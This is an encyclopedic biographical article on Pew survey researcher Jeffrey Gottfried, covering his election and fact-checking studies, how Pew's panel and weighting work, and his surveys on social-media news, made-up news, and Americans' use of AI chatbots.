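# Jeffrey Gottfried: From News Research to Surveys on AI at Pew Research Center

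## Who is Jeffrey Gottfried, and how did he come to Pew Research Center?

Jeffrey Gottfried is an American survey researcher and an associate director of research at Pew Research Center, a US organisation that polls the public and takes no position on policy. He studies how Americans use the internet and other technologies, including AI, and how they think these technologies affect society. He trained in political communication, the study of how campaigns and the news media affect what citizens know and how they vote. He studied Americans' news habits for about a decade before technology became his main subject.

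People who argue about AI often cite how the public uses it or what the public fears from it, and journalists regularly take the figures from Pew's surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published on 17 June, reported that more Americans were using chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answer in conversation, and that views of AI tilted negative even among younger adults. A day later, the ABC News writers Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, cited its finding that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. How far such a figure can be trusted depends on who answered, how the researchers found them and what the question was. Gottfried had worked on such problems since graduate school.

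### From Philadelphia to Pew

Gottfried completed his Ph.D. in communication in 2012 at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. He then became the Howard Deshong Postdoctoral Fellow at the university's Annenberg Public Policy Center. His profile there, *Jeff Gottfried*, lists his main interest as the influence of campaigns and news media during American elections, with research methods as a second. He was also first author of a 2013 article on whether the effect of televised sexual content on adolescents' behaviour depends on the type of programme.

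Gottfried was publishing with Pew by the autumn of 2013. The earliest entry in Pew Research Center's list of his publications, *Jeffrey Gottfried*, is *The Role of News on Facebook*, dated 24 October. A second report on news and social media followed three weeks later.

Pew's website prints an author's present title above old reports, so his job titles after that are easy to get wrong. He was a research associate in June 2014 and still was in May 2016. By 17 October 2016 he had been promoted to senior researcher (Barthel, Gottfried and Lu, 2016, *Acknowledgments*). He had the same title in June 2022, in a list of the team behind a survey of journalists (Gottfried, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022, *Acknowledgments*). He later became an associate director.

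### Campaigns, courts and voters' memories

In his 2012 dissertation, *Get a cue already! How election campaigns matter in different informational environments*, Gottfried asked what campaigns do in low-information elections, such as contests for judgeships. Most research on campaign effects had dealt with prominent races, in which voters hear much more about the candidates. His adviser was Michael X. Delli Carpini, the dean of the Annenberg School.

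He used two main sets of data from Pennsylvania. One was an experiment within a panel survey in which researchers interviewed the same people three times during the 2007 judicial elections. The other was a survey taken straight after the 2010 midterm elections. In the judicial races, voters relied more on simple cues such as a candidate's party. In the midterms, they relied more on issues and candidates' personal traits, and by his measure they made better decisions. People who saw more of a judicial campaign relied more on cues, while those who saw more of a midterm campaign relied more on traits and chose better. Contrary to his expectation, exposure to the campaign increased the use of issues at the same rate in both settings. It raised turnout more in the judicial races.

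The two elections also differed in year, in the offices at stake and in how Gottfried gathered his data. With only one election of each kind, he could not fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of how much voters knew.

Gottfried also worked on an experiment about the courts around the 2007 races. Pennsylvania elects its judges, and some legal scholars worried that rougher campaigning would make courts seem like just another political body. Gibson, Gottfried and colleagues (2011) tested that worry in *The Effects of Judicial Campaign Activity on the Legitimacy of Courts*. They defined legitimacy as citizens' readiness to accept a court's right to decide even when they dislike the decision. They interviewed Pennsylvanians before, during and after the election of 6 November 2007, and used a web survey to show them real material from judicial races. Some of it was traditional,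 such as ads presenting group endorsements, and some consisted of strong attacks.

Politicised ads detracted from support for the courts, although attack ads did practically no more harm than traditional ones. Over the same weeks, however, support rose among all respondents, including those who had seen the most politicised material. The political scientist James L. Gibson and his co-authors concluded that such ads reduce the benefit of an election but don't cancel it. Their evidence for the harm is stronger than their evidence for the benefit, because they controlled who saw which ad and could attribute differences between groups to the ads. The evidence for the general rise in support is a before-and-after comparison, with no group of Pennsylvanians kept out of the election, so other events that autumn could have contributed to the rise. Gottfried, the second of the four authors, was still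 a doctoral student at the time, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The other two were Delli Carpini and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the policy center's director.

His next paper, with Lauren Kogen as first author, was about how to measure when voters make up their minds. Political scientists usually used one of two methods. In the recall method, interviewers ask people when they decided. In the panel method, researchers interview the same people several times during a campaign and look for the point after which their stated choice stops changing. A voter who names Barack Obama in July and October and then votes for him is an early decider under the panel method, but if an interviewer asks her afterwards, she may say she decided in the last week.

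In *I Knew it All Along!*, Kogen and Gottfried (2011) compared the methods using data from the 2008 National Annenberg Election Survey. They found that the two measure different concepts and are not interchangeable. They proposed a new category, "uncommitted early deciders", for voters who never change their intention but commit to it only late. The panel method has its own weakness, since a voter who switches and then switches back between two interviews appears constant. The article appeared online in October 2011 and in print in 2012. The subject remained relevant to Gottfried's work at Pew, where most of what he measured, such as where people get their news or whether they have ever used a chatbot, comes from people's own accounts of what they do.

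### Fact-checkers, Colbert and the problem of cause

By 2012, websites that rate the accuracy of politicians' statements had become a regular part of American campaign coverage. In *Did Fact Checking Matter in the 2012 Presidential Campaign?*, Gottfried, Hardy and colleagues (2013) asked whether these sites left voters better informed. They used a telephone survey that the Annenberg center ran in several waves around the election.

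The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *The Public Still has a Lot to Learn* (2012) reports results from the first wave. Between 13 and 19 September, interviewers asked 1,522 adults how accurate statements from the campaign were, along with other factual questions. On average, respondents got 45.7% of the thirty questions right. The 133 people who had gone to a fact-checking site to check a claim about a candidate got 55.5% right, compared with 45.3% for the 1,362 who had not, a gap of about three questions. The gap remained statistically significant after the analysts controlled for party, ideology, gender, age, education, race and how closely people were following the election. People who had used a news website to check a claim also did better than those who had not, by 52.6% to 44.9%.

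Gottfried and his co-authors argued that long-form fact-checking "can increase the accuracy of voters' perceptions". The September gap alone cannot establish that, because visitors to fact-checking sites may have learned from them or may have gone there because they already knew more about the race than other people did. Statistical controls can adjust for differences the researchers measured, such as education, but not for those they didn't measure, which might include curiosity or a good memory.

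Nyhan and Reifler (2016), in *Estimating Fact-checking's Effects*, raised this objection to the 2013 article and ran an experiment that could answer it. During the 2014 midterm campaign, they randomly assigned about half of a panel to read articles from PolitiFact, a national fact-checking organisation, and the rest to read press releases with no political content. Participants read three texts in each of three rounds and had up to three attempts to answer a question about each text. After the election, those who had read the fact-checks knew substantially more about the issues covered in them than those who had not. Because the texts were assigned at random, prior interest could not account for the difference.

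The experiment supports the 2013 article's main claim that people can learn from fact-checks, but it does not show that the ten-point gap measures how much they learn. Nyhan and Reifler's participants had to pay closer attention than a casual website visitor does. The same study also found that educated and well-informed people were the most interested in fact-checking, as one would expect if many of the 133 already knew more.

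A similar doubt applies to a study that ended up on television. *Stephen Colbert's Civic Lesson* (2014), by Hardy, Gottfried and colleagues, looked at *The Colbert Report*, a satirical programme in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative host. Starting in 2011, with advice from a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, Colbert set up two organisations as a running story on the show. The first was a super PAC, a political committee that can take unlimited donations. The second was a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can take anonymous donations, and it passed the money on to the super PAC.

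Researchers interviewed 1,232 adults by telephone between 13 and 23 December 2012. Viewers of the programme believed they knew more about these groups than other people did, and the survey found that they did know more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (2014), credited the show with a larger effect on knowledge than CNN, Fox News, MSNBC, broadcast news, talk radio or newspapers. Bruce Hardy, the lead author, attributed this to the show's continuing story and its humour. Gottfried was the second of four authors and worked at Pew by then.

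The paper said that watching the show increased knowledge, but the survey showed only that viewers knew more. People who enjoy jokes about campaign finance may already have known something about it. The narrow subject gives the paper's claim some support, because Colbert had returned to these organisations over more than a year, and a general interest in politics should have produced similar scores among newspaper readers and cable news viewers. Still, the researchers did only one round of interviews. To measure learning directly, they would have had to test the same people before and after Colbert founded his super PAC, or pick at random who watched. Hardy's two reasons are more speculative still, since the survey gave him no way to compare the story with and without the jokes. The Penn Gazette reported that Colbert protested on air that he "never intended to be an educator" and asked whether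 he would next be paid like one.

### What Pew does, and how its panel works

At Annenberg, Gottfried and his co-authors studied what changes voters' knowledge and choices. Most Pew surveys instead measure what share of adults do something or hold a view, how that share differs between groups, and how it changes over the years. These figures don't show causes, but they do depend on the people who answered fairly representing those who did not.

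Pew Research Center is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder. Other foundations support particular lines of work, as the Knight Foundation did for the Center's research on journalism. The Center does no work for hire and chooses its own topics. Gottfried takes part in every stage of a project. He helps frame the research questions, designs questionnaires, analyses the answers, writes the reports, and briefs academics and journalists on the results. In his current biography, the Center also describes him as an expert in focus groups and in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts or broadcasts.

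Pew's main source of data on US opinion is the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains that people can't volunteer; recruiters draw households at random from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses, ask the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey, and then invite that person to join. From the panel's creation in 2014 until 2018, recruiters dialled random telephone numbers instead. Pew pays members a small amount for each survey and often surveys only part of the panel, for example 5,000 people.

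Panel members answer online or, since mid-2024, by telephone with an interviewer if they prefer. For about eight years before that, the panel was online only, and Pew supplied tablets and data plans to households without internet. These arrangements matter for research on technology because a panel without people who stay offline would overstate how many Americans use almost any digital product.

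One risk of repeatedly asking people about a topic is that they may start to take more interest in it, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. Most studies, including one by Pew, suggest that it does little serious damage to the data. Pew adds new panel members every year and checks for the effect by comparing their answers with those of long-standing members.

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2018) reports a response rate of 70% for a survey conducted on 7–13 November 2018. Pew invited 13,570 panel members, and 9,451 answered. That rate counts only people who were already on the panel. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who ignored the recruitment survey, declined to join or dropped out later, was 3.3%.

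A rate that low biases a survey only when the people who take part differ from those who don't on what the researchers want to measure. Pew tries to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose that college graduates make up half of the respondents but only a third of all adults. Each graduate's answer then counts as two thirds of an answer, and everyone else's as one and a third. In practice, Pew starts from each member's chance of selection and then adjusts the sample to match several known facts about the population at once. Like the controls in the fact-checking study, weighting corrects only for traits that the researchers know about. If graduates who join panels are more at ease with computers than graduates who don't, weighting by education leaves that difference in place.

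The 2018 survey had a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. If half of the respondents gave some answer, the true figure would probably be between 48.3% and 51.7%, assuming that random sampling was the only source of error. For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is at most about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, or 1.0 points for 9,451 people. Pew's margin is larger mainly because unequal weights make a sample less precise, so the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,300 people. The margin is wider for subgroups, such as adults under 30, and doesn't account for badly worded questions or for differences between people who joined and people who refused that the weights don't correct.

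### Whose views, and whose work

Gottfried often speaks to the press about what Americans think. Pew Research Center's experts make no policy recommendations because the organisation is strictly neutral. In a typical statement, about the June 2026 survey, he said, "AI is no longer the future; for many, it's here and now," and described Americans' relationship with AI as complex (The Next Web, 2026). Both remarks summarise survey answers rather than give his own opinion. The article's criticism of the federal government for failing to produce a coherent framework for AI came from the outlet, not from Gottfried.

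The reports are also joint work. *Americans and AI 2026* has six authors, though Pew's recommended citation lists only the organisation. The 2022 survey of journalists had four names in its byline and a research team of 17, including a survey methods specialist but not counting editors and designers. Gottfried is listed first on both reports, which suggests that he led the work but doesn't show which questions he wrote or which conclusions he drafted.

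In June 2026, Pew Research Center's database record *Jeffrey Gottfried* linked 180 items to his name, but the number of distinct studies is probably well below that. Pew splits many reports into several web pages, and even the acknowledgments of the 2016 and 2022 reports are separate pages with his byline. His list of publications also includes *The Role of News on Facebook* twice.

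## What did his research on news, social media and journalists find?

Gottfried's first two reports at Pew drew on the same survey. Between 21 August and 2 September 2013, 5,173 adults answered questions about social networking sites on KnowledgePanel, an online panel run by the research company GfK. Pew did not yet have its own panel. *The Role of News on Facebook* (Mitchell, Kiley and colleagues, 2013), on which Gottfried was the third of four authors, described news on the site as "a common but incidental experience". Of Facebook's adult users, 47% said they ever got news there, or 30% of all adults. Most of these news users (78%) came across it while they were on Facebook for other reasons. One respondent wrote, "News on Facebook is just something that happens." Only 4% of the news users called the site their most important way of getting news.

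The report suggested that such accidental encounters might bring news to people who would otherwise go without. Among people who got news on Facebook, 47% of less frequent news followers called the site an important source, compared with 38% of heavy news followers. This is weak support, because people can call a source important without learning anything there that they would have missed, and 75% of Facebook news users said they saw the same news elsewhere. There is better evidence that the encounters were accidental. Only 16% of Facebook users gave news as a major reason for visiting, and about two thirds of those who got news there followed no news organisation or journalist on the site.

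In November, Pew Research Center's *News Use Across Social Media Platforms* (2013) compared 11 sites using the same survey. It combined the share of adults who used each site with the share of those users who got news there. Of the users of Reddit, a discussion site, 62% got news there, but only 3% of adults used it, so just 2% of the population got news there. Only a fifth of YouTube's users got news on the site, but because half of all adults used it, its news audience was five times as large as Reddit's.

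### The 62% figure

Gottfried and Shearer (2016) updated this work in *News Use Across Social Media Platforms 2016*. They surveyed 4,654 members of the American Trends Panel about nine sites between 12 January and 8 February 2016, and mainly found that 62% of US adults got news on social media.

That figure combines the 18% of adults who said they often got news from a social networking site, the 26% who said sometimes and the 18% who said hardly ever. The other 38% said never. Without the people who hardly ever did so, the share drops to 44%. While 18% often got news from social media, 46% often watched local television news and 28% often got news from a website or app. About the same share, 20%, often read printed newspapers as often got news from social media.

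The survey defined news as information about events or issues beyond a person's own friends and relatives, which covers sport and celebrities as well as elections. In the 2013 survey, 73% of Facebook news users regularly saw entertainment news there, and 55% saw news about national politics and government. The 62% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans followed the 2016 campaign on social media.

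For individual sites, the researchers asked users whether they ever got "news or news headlines" there, and then worked out the reach among all adults. Facebook had 67% of adults as users, and 66% of those users got news on it:

0.67 × 0.66 ≈ 0.44, or 44% of US adults.

Coincidentally, 44% of adults also got news on social media at least sometimes. The same calculation gives about 10% of adults for YouTube (48% used it, and 21% of its users got news there) and 9% for Twitter (16% and 59%). Twitter users were almost three times as likely as YouTube users to get news on their site, but YouTube had three times as many users, so the two news audiences were about equal.

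Gottfried and Shearer warned that differences in method could explain some of the apparent 13-point rise in the share of adults getting news on social media since 2012, when it was 49%. Pew had asked the 2012 question by telephone, had asked about "seeing" news rather than "getting" it, and had combined separate items on social media and Twitter. The later survey had a cumulative response rate of 2.9% and a margin of sampling error of 2.4 points, or 9.5 points for the 288 Reddit users in the sample.

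Pew weighted the sample so that the shares getting news from ten social networks matched those in another Pew survey, from March and April 2016. This may have corrected for panel members who were unusually keen on online news, but any errors in the other survey would also partly affect the results for individual sites.

News outlets tended to overstate the finding. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, said the report showed extensive use of social media "as a primary news source". The survey had asked how often people got news there, and only 18% answered "often". A year later, *Most American Adults Get News From Social Media* (2017), a Reuters article published by Fortune, said that 67% of adults "somewhat rely" on social media for news. That total included the 20% of adults who hardly ever got news there.

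The 67% came from Shearer and Gottfried's *News Use Across Social Media Platforms 2017*, a survey of 4,971 panel members in August 2017. The growth came mainly from groups that had used social media less for news. The share rose from 45% to 55% among people aged 50 and over, from 60% to 69% among adults without a bachelor's degree, and from 64% to 74% among nonwhite adults. Twitter changed most, with 74% of its users getting news there, up from 59%. Shearer and Gottfried connected this with Donald Trump's habit of making announcements on the platform. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask users why they saw more news.

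The overall rise of five points is probably real, because the margin of error for the difference would be about √(2.4² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points, if the two samples were independent. The share reporting use at least "sometimes" rose by only three points, from 44% to 47%, which could be due to chance. Security Magazine reported that the total in 2018 was 68%, practically the same as the year before.

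Pew has since changed how it presents the measure. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) gives a figure of 59% from an August 2026 survey of 5,166 adults, which leaves out people who only rarely get news on social media. When the same answers are compared, the share of Americans who get news there has risen, even though 59% is lower than the old figure of 62%.

| Year | Often | Sometimes | Hardly ever / rarely | Never | At least sometimes | Any use | Source |
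|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18% | 26% | 18% | 38% | 44% | 62% | Gottfried and Shearer |
| 2017 | 20% | 27% | 20% | 33% | 47% | 67% | Shearer and Gottfried |
| 2020 | 23% | 30% | 18% | 29% | 53% | 71% | Atske |
| 2026 | 26% | 33% | 17% | 23% | 59% | 76% | Atske |

The comparison is still approximate. In the newer surveys, people who do not say they get news on digital devices count as "never", and "rarely" has replaced "hardly ever". Pew also now asks whether users "regularly" get news on a given site, not whether they "ever" do, so Facebook's 40% in 2026 can't be compared with its 44% in 2016. YouTube's growth is clear despite the stricter wording, since 34% of adults now regularly get news there and only 10% ever did in 2016. On TikTok, which the 2016 report did not cover, 20% of adults and 39% of those under 30 regularly get news. The 2026 fact sheet does not credit Gottfried.

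### Telling factual statements from opinions

Pew Research Center's page on Gottfried features an analysis in which 59% of adults said the news media should present the facts alone, without interpretation. People can act on that preference more easily if they can tell facts from interpretation.

In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), Mitchell, Gottfried and two colleagues tested whether adults could tell the two kinds of statement apart. Between 22 February and 4 March 2018, 5,035 adults read short statements and sorted each one as factual, "whether you think it is accurate or not", or as opinion, "whether you agree with it or not". The researchers called a statement factual if evidence could prove or disprove it. The five factual statements included one that health care costs per person in the US are the highest in the developed world, and the five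 opinions included one that abortion should be legal in most cases. Two "borderline" statements, including one that voter fraud had undermined the results of US elections, did not count towards the scores.

All five factual statements were true, although respondents did not know this. About 26% of adults classified all five correctly, and 28% got no more than two right. For the five opinion statements, the figures were 35% and 22%. The report called the public's performance "only a little better than random guesses" because 72% got at least three factual statements right and 78% got at least three opinions right, while someone tossing a coin would do so half the time. That description understates how well the top scorers did, since a coin-tosser would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

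People who knew more about politics did better, as did confident and frequent internet users. Among people with a lot of trust in national news organisations, 39% got every factual statement right, compared with 18% of those with little or no trust. These differences remained when the researchers accounted for education. Interest in news made little difference.

Party loyalty also affected the answers. Among Democrats, 89% classified the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats were more likely to mistake an opinion that appealed to their side for a fact. Some 37% of them classified the claim that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy as factual, compared with 17% of Republicans. In a separate experiment with other statements, the researchers attached the names of news outlets to some of them. This had little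 effect, except that Republicans correctly classified factual statements labeled Fox News 77% of the time, compared with 69% for Democrats.

Several critics objected to the test itself. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018), a philosophy and politics blog, argued that it treated moral claims as mere opinion, although philosophers disagree about whether they can be objectively true. In Econlib's *Hopefully you can’t separate facts from opinions…*, Firey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that a statement can be both a fact and somebody's opinion. He also criticized particular items, pointing out that economists regularly study the effects of a higher minimum wage. He argued that the supposedly factual statement that the armed group ISIS had lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017 depends on what counts as significant.

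Later work supports Firey's point about ISIS. The political scientists Mettler and Mondak (2024) reused the item in *Fact-opinion differentiation* and wrote that in retrospect they would call it borderline. His minimum-wage example is less convincing. Research can estimate how many jobs a higher wage would eliminate and how it would change incomes, but people who accept the same estimates can still disagree about what is "essential" for an economy's health.

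Pew's researchers had anticipated some of the confusion over words. Amy Mitchell, then Pew's director of journalism research, explained in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, published with the report, that they had tested several versions of the question to make sure respondents would not take "factual" to mean "true". They had also left out false factual statements to keep the exercise from becoming a knowledge quiz. Even so, they did not give respondents full definitions. "We didn't want to fully hold their hands," co-author Michael Barthel said in an NPR article, WKNO FM's *It's Easier To Call A Fact A Fact* (2018). Some wrong answers may therefore come from people who could reason well enough but used the words differently from Pew. That would lower the overall scores, but it would not easily explain why Democrats and Republicans erred in opposite directions.

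Mettler and Mondak put Pew's ten scored statements into a 2019 survey by the polling firm YouGov, and respondents classified an average of 64.6% correctly, a little below Pew's 69.3%. They also added a false factual claim, that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, and only 26% correctly called it a statement of fact. Pew's factual statements were all true, so its survey left out the kind that people seem to find hardest to classify. Respondents with more education and political knowledge made fewer random mistakes, but they made about as many mistakes in favour of their own party as everyone else.

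The party gaps in Pew's results are probably too large. In their 2025 article *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair suspected that some people call a statement an opinion to show that they dislike it. In experiments in the United States and Israel, they let some respondents say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before asking them to classify it. Pew had asked in the reverse order. The gaps between political camps shrank, and Graham and Yair estimated that insincere answers inflate them by 50–60% in the United States. If that average applied to the item on Obama's birthplace, the 26-point gap in Pew's survey would be closer to 17. Accuracy did not improve, because some people had also been giving the right answer for partisan reasons.

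### Made-up news and trust in journalists

Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2019) surveyed 6,127 adults between 19 February and 4 March 2019 for *Many Americans Say Made-Up News Is a Critical Problem*. Gottfried was again the second author, this time of five. Half of Americans regarded made-up news and information as a critical problem for the country, according to a chapter of the report, *Americans see made-up news as a bigger problem than other key issues* (Pew Research Center, 2019). More people called it a very big problem than said the same of terrorism, climate change or racism. Only drug addiction, the cost of health care, the political system and the income gap ranked higher (Axios, 2019). About 68% thought made-up news greatly affected Americans' confidence in government.

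Gottfried confirmed to the trade publication Next TV that the survey avoided the term "fake news", which Trump was applying to outlets whose stories he disliked. The survey asked about "made-up news" instead, but mostly left respondents to define it, so one person might have had invented stories on Facebook in mind and another a critical report on CNN. The results therefore measure people's alarm and can't show how much false news they saw. Gottfried also spoke of perceptions when he told Smolcic Larson (2019), in *Americans more concerned about made-up news than climate change*, that Americans "perceive it as impacting our democratic systems".

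Respondents blamed politicians and activists for made-up news far more than they blamed journalists, yet they thought it was mainly up to journalists to fix the problem. The Benton Institute, a communications policy organisation, highlighted a sharp partisan split, with 58% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats believing that journalists created a lot of made-up news.

This fits the 2018 test, in which 35% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans had a lot of trust in the information they got from national news organisations. Republicans were also more sceptical of news on social media. In Pew's 2018 survey on social media news, 72% of the Republicans who got news there expected it to be inaccurate, compared with 46% of the Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* links to a more recent summary in which Republicans are still much less likely than Democrats to trust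 national news organisations.

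## How did his work come to include generative AI?

The 2019 survey on made-up news also asked about altered videos and images. Gottfried reported the answers in Pew Research Center's *About three-quarters of Americans favor steps to restrict altered videos and images* (2019), a brief article dated 14 June. He is the only author named on it. The article mentions "deepfakes", fabricated or altered footage made with AI, so it is an early link between his research on misinformation and AI-made content.

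In the survey, 77% of adults wanted steps to restrict altered videos and images intended to mislead, while 22% preferred to protect the freedom to publish and see them. Support for restrictions was 77% among both Republicans and Democrats, although the two groups disagreed sharply in the same survey about whether journalists create made-up news. The result shows broad support for some kind of action but is little evidence of support for any particular law, because few people will defend material "intended to mislead" and the question did not specify whether governments or companies would act.

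About two thirds of adults (66%) said they came across altered videos and images at least sometimes. The article took this as a sign of the material's "substantial reach", but people can report only the fakes they notice, and they may mistake genuine footage for fakes. Some 53% said they found altered videos and images easy to recognise, while 61% thought this was too much to ask of the average American. The survey didn't test whether people could recognise them. It also covered every kind of alteration, so a clip slowed down with ordinary editing software counted as much as a deepfake.

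### The move to the technology team

Gottfried was a senior researcher in journalism when he wrote that article, according to a biography on the World Economic Forum's website. In 2020 he gave feedback on a study of dating in the digital age, according to its acknowledgments (Pew Research Center, 2020). His own subject remained the news, and in June 2022 he was listed first on the survey of journalists.

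An archived biography from September 2023 still described him as an expert on news and information. On 16 November 2023, Pew's internet and technology team published an article on ChatGPT with his name on it. A report on teenagers and social media followed on 11 December, and ICTlogy's bibliography lists him as the third of the report's three authors. The acknowledgments of a report by Anderson (2024), dated 29 April, give his title as associate director of internet and technology research. In May 2024, Pew Research Center listed him among its experts under that heading.

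He therefore probably changed teams between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. If the September biography was up to date, he moved near the end of that period, but organisations are often slow to update such pages. Pew's biographies give no reason for the move.

He continued to work on his old subjects. One biography that Pew Research Center published after the move lists digital news habits, trust in social media and misinformation among the topics of his reports. Another, on the Family Online Safety Institute's website, lists AI, social media and the role of technology in teenagers' lives. He also led work in the new team. The acknowledgments of one of its reports list Gottfried as the only primary researcher and Monica Anderson, the team's director, among the supporting staff.

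### Teenagers and ChatGPT

Olivia Sidoti and Gottfried wrote the November 2023 article, *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT*, for Pew Research Center. The research company Ipsos surveyed 1,453 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 26 September and 23 October 2023. It recruited them through their parents, who belonged to KnowledgePanel, the online panel also used for Pew's 2013 survey on social media.

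The headline figure applies only to teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT. Two thirds had, and 19% of those had used it for schoolwork:

0.67 × 0.19 ≈ 0.13, or 13% of all US teenagers.

The oldest pupils and those who knew most about ChatGPT were the most likely to have used it for schoolwork. Of the teenagers who had heard a lot about it, 36% had used it this way, compared with 10% of those who had heard a little. Awareness was higher in richer households, with 75% of teenagers in households earning at least $75,000 a year having heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41% in those earning under $30,000.

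A year later, Ipsos surveyed 1,391 teenagers between 18 September and 10 October 2024, and the share who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled to 26%. Pew Research Center published the results in January 2025 in *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. According to mguhlin's blog post *Catching Up with AI*, Sidoti, Eugenie Park and Gottfried wrote the report.

In the two articles, roughly 70% of teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT called it acceptable for researching a new topic in 2023, and 54% of all teenagers did in 2024. Because the percentages are for different groups, they don't mean that teenagers had become less tolerant of ChatGPT. Dividing the 2024 figures by 0.79, the share of teenagers who had heard of it by then, makes the two years comparable.

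| Among teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Had used it for schoolwork | 19% | 33% |
| Acceptable for researching new topics | about 70% | 68% |
| Acceptable for solving maths problems | 39% | 37% |
| Acceptable for writing essays | 20% | 23% |

Teenagers' views of what was acceptable hardly changed, while their use of ChatGPT rose a great deal. Growing awareness explains only a small part of the increase. If awareness had stayed at 67% and 33% of those who knew of ChatGPT had used it, about 22% of all teenagers would still have used it.

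The rise was also larger among Black and Hispanic teenagers than among White teenagers. In 2023, between 11% and 13% of each group had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. In 2024, the figure was 31% for both Black and Hispanic teenagers and 22% for White teenagers. These figures are self-reported, and some teenagers may have kept quiet about work that their teachers would call cheating. That would make the true level higher, but it could explain the doubling only if teenagers had become much more open about it within a year.

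The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reported in February that 54% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for tasks such as researching assignments or solving maths problems. Use has probably grown since the earlier two Pew surveys, but the difference between 26% and 54% can't show by how much, because Pew had previously asked only about ChatGPT and now asked about any chatbot, including Microsoft's Copilot.

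### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) was the largest Pew study of AI opinion that Gottfried had worked on up to then. He was the third of its five authors, all of whom are listed in the acknowledgments as primary researchers. In August 2024, the researchers surveyed 5,410 members of the American Trends Panel. Between August and October, they put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, and they then interviewed 30 of the experts at length.

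The experts were far more hopeful than the public. Over half of them (56%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. They were also more likely to be more excited than concerned about AI in daily life (47%, compared with 11% of the public). The public was more likely to think AI would lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of experts).

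The figures for the public are more reliable than those for the experts. Pew can weight the public's answers because the census and other sources describe the adult population, but no such description of AI experts exists. The researchers found experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and they reported the answers unweighted, so the expert percentages describe only the people who replied. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. The gap between experts and the public, which is the main finding, would still be very large.

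The optimism did not extend to the news, where only small shares of either group expected AI to have a good effect and about half or more of each expected fewer jobs for journalists. Among the experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public.

Pew published the public's answers in more detail in a separate article, *Americans largely foresee AI having negative effects on news, journalists* (28 April 2025). Michael Lipka of the journalism team was its sole author, and it used the same August 2024 survey. Half of adults expected AI to harm the news people get over the next 20 years, 10% expected it to help, and 23% expected equal harm and help. Even among people who thought AI would be good for the country overall, only 34% thought it would be good for the news. Among all adults, 59% expected AI to lead to fewer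 journalism jobs, and 5% expected more.

Lipka also reported that 41% of adults thought AI would write a news story worse than a journalist would, while 19% thought it would do better and 20% about the same. They were judging AI as they knew it in the summer of 2024. Although Republicans had less trust in national news organisations, they were about as likely as Democrats to think AI would do the better job (21% to 18%) and slightly more likely to expect it to harm the news (54% to 49%).

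### Getting news from chatbots

Asking people what they expect AI to do to the news is different from asking whether they get news from it. To find out whether they do, Pew's journalism team could ask how often people get news from AI, from "often" to "never", as Gottfried and Elisa Shearer had done with social media in 2016. Lipka and Kirsten Eddy, without Gottfried as a co-author, reported the results on 1 October 2025 in *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*.

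Of 5,153 adults surveyed between 18 and 24 August 2025, 2% said they often got news from chatbots, 7% said sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. In total, 25% got news from chatbots at least rarely. In 2016, 62% got news from social media, about two and a half times as many. The ratio rises to about five to one (44% to 9%) when only "often" and "sometimes" are counted, and to about nine to one for "often" alone. Most people who got news from chatbots did so rarely, while fewer than a third of social media's news users in 2016 said "hardly ever".

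The stricter count is the better guide to habits, since asking ChatGPT one question about an election is enough to make someone a "rare" user. Neither comparison is exact, because the wording differed slightly and people may be unsure what counts as getting news from a chatbot. Someone who reads an AI-written summary above search results, for example, might not think of it as a chatbot.

The nine years between the surveys matter more. Social media has since grown as a source of news, so a comparison with its present audience would make the chatbot audience look even smaller. But ChatGPT was less than three years old in August 2025, while Facebook was about nine years old when Gottfried's first Pew report found that 30% of adults got news there. For such a new product, 25% is not low, even if few of those people relied on it.

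Pew also asked people who got news from chatbots about the quality of that news, as it had done for social media. A third found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy and 42% were not sure. About half said they at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate, including 59% of users under 30 and 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may have received worse answers or may have been quicker to notice errors, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Answers did not differ much by party, unlike in Pew's 2018 survey on the accuracy of news on social media.

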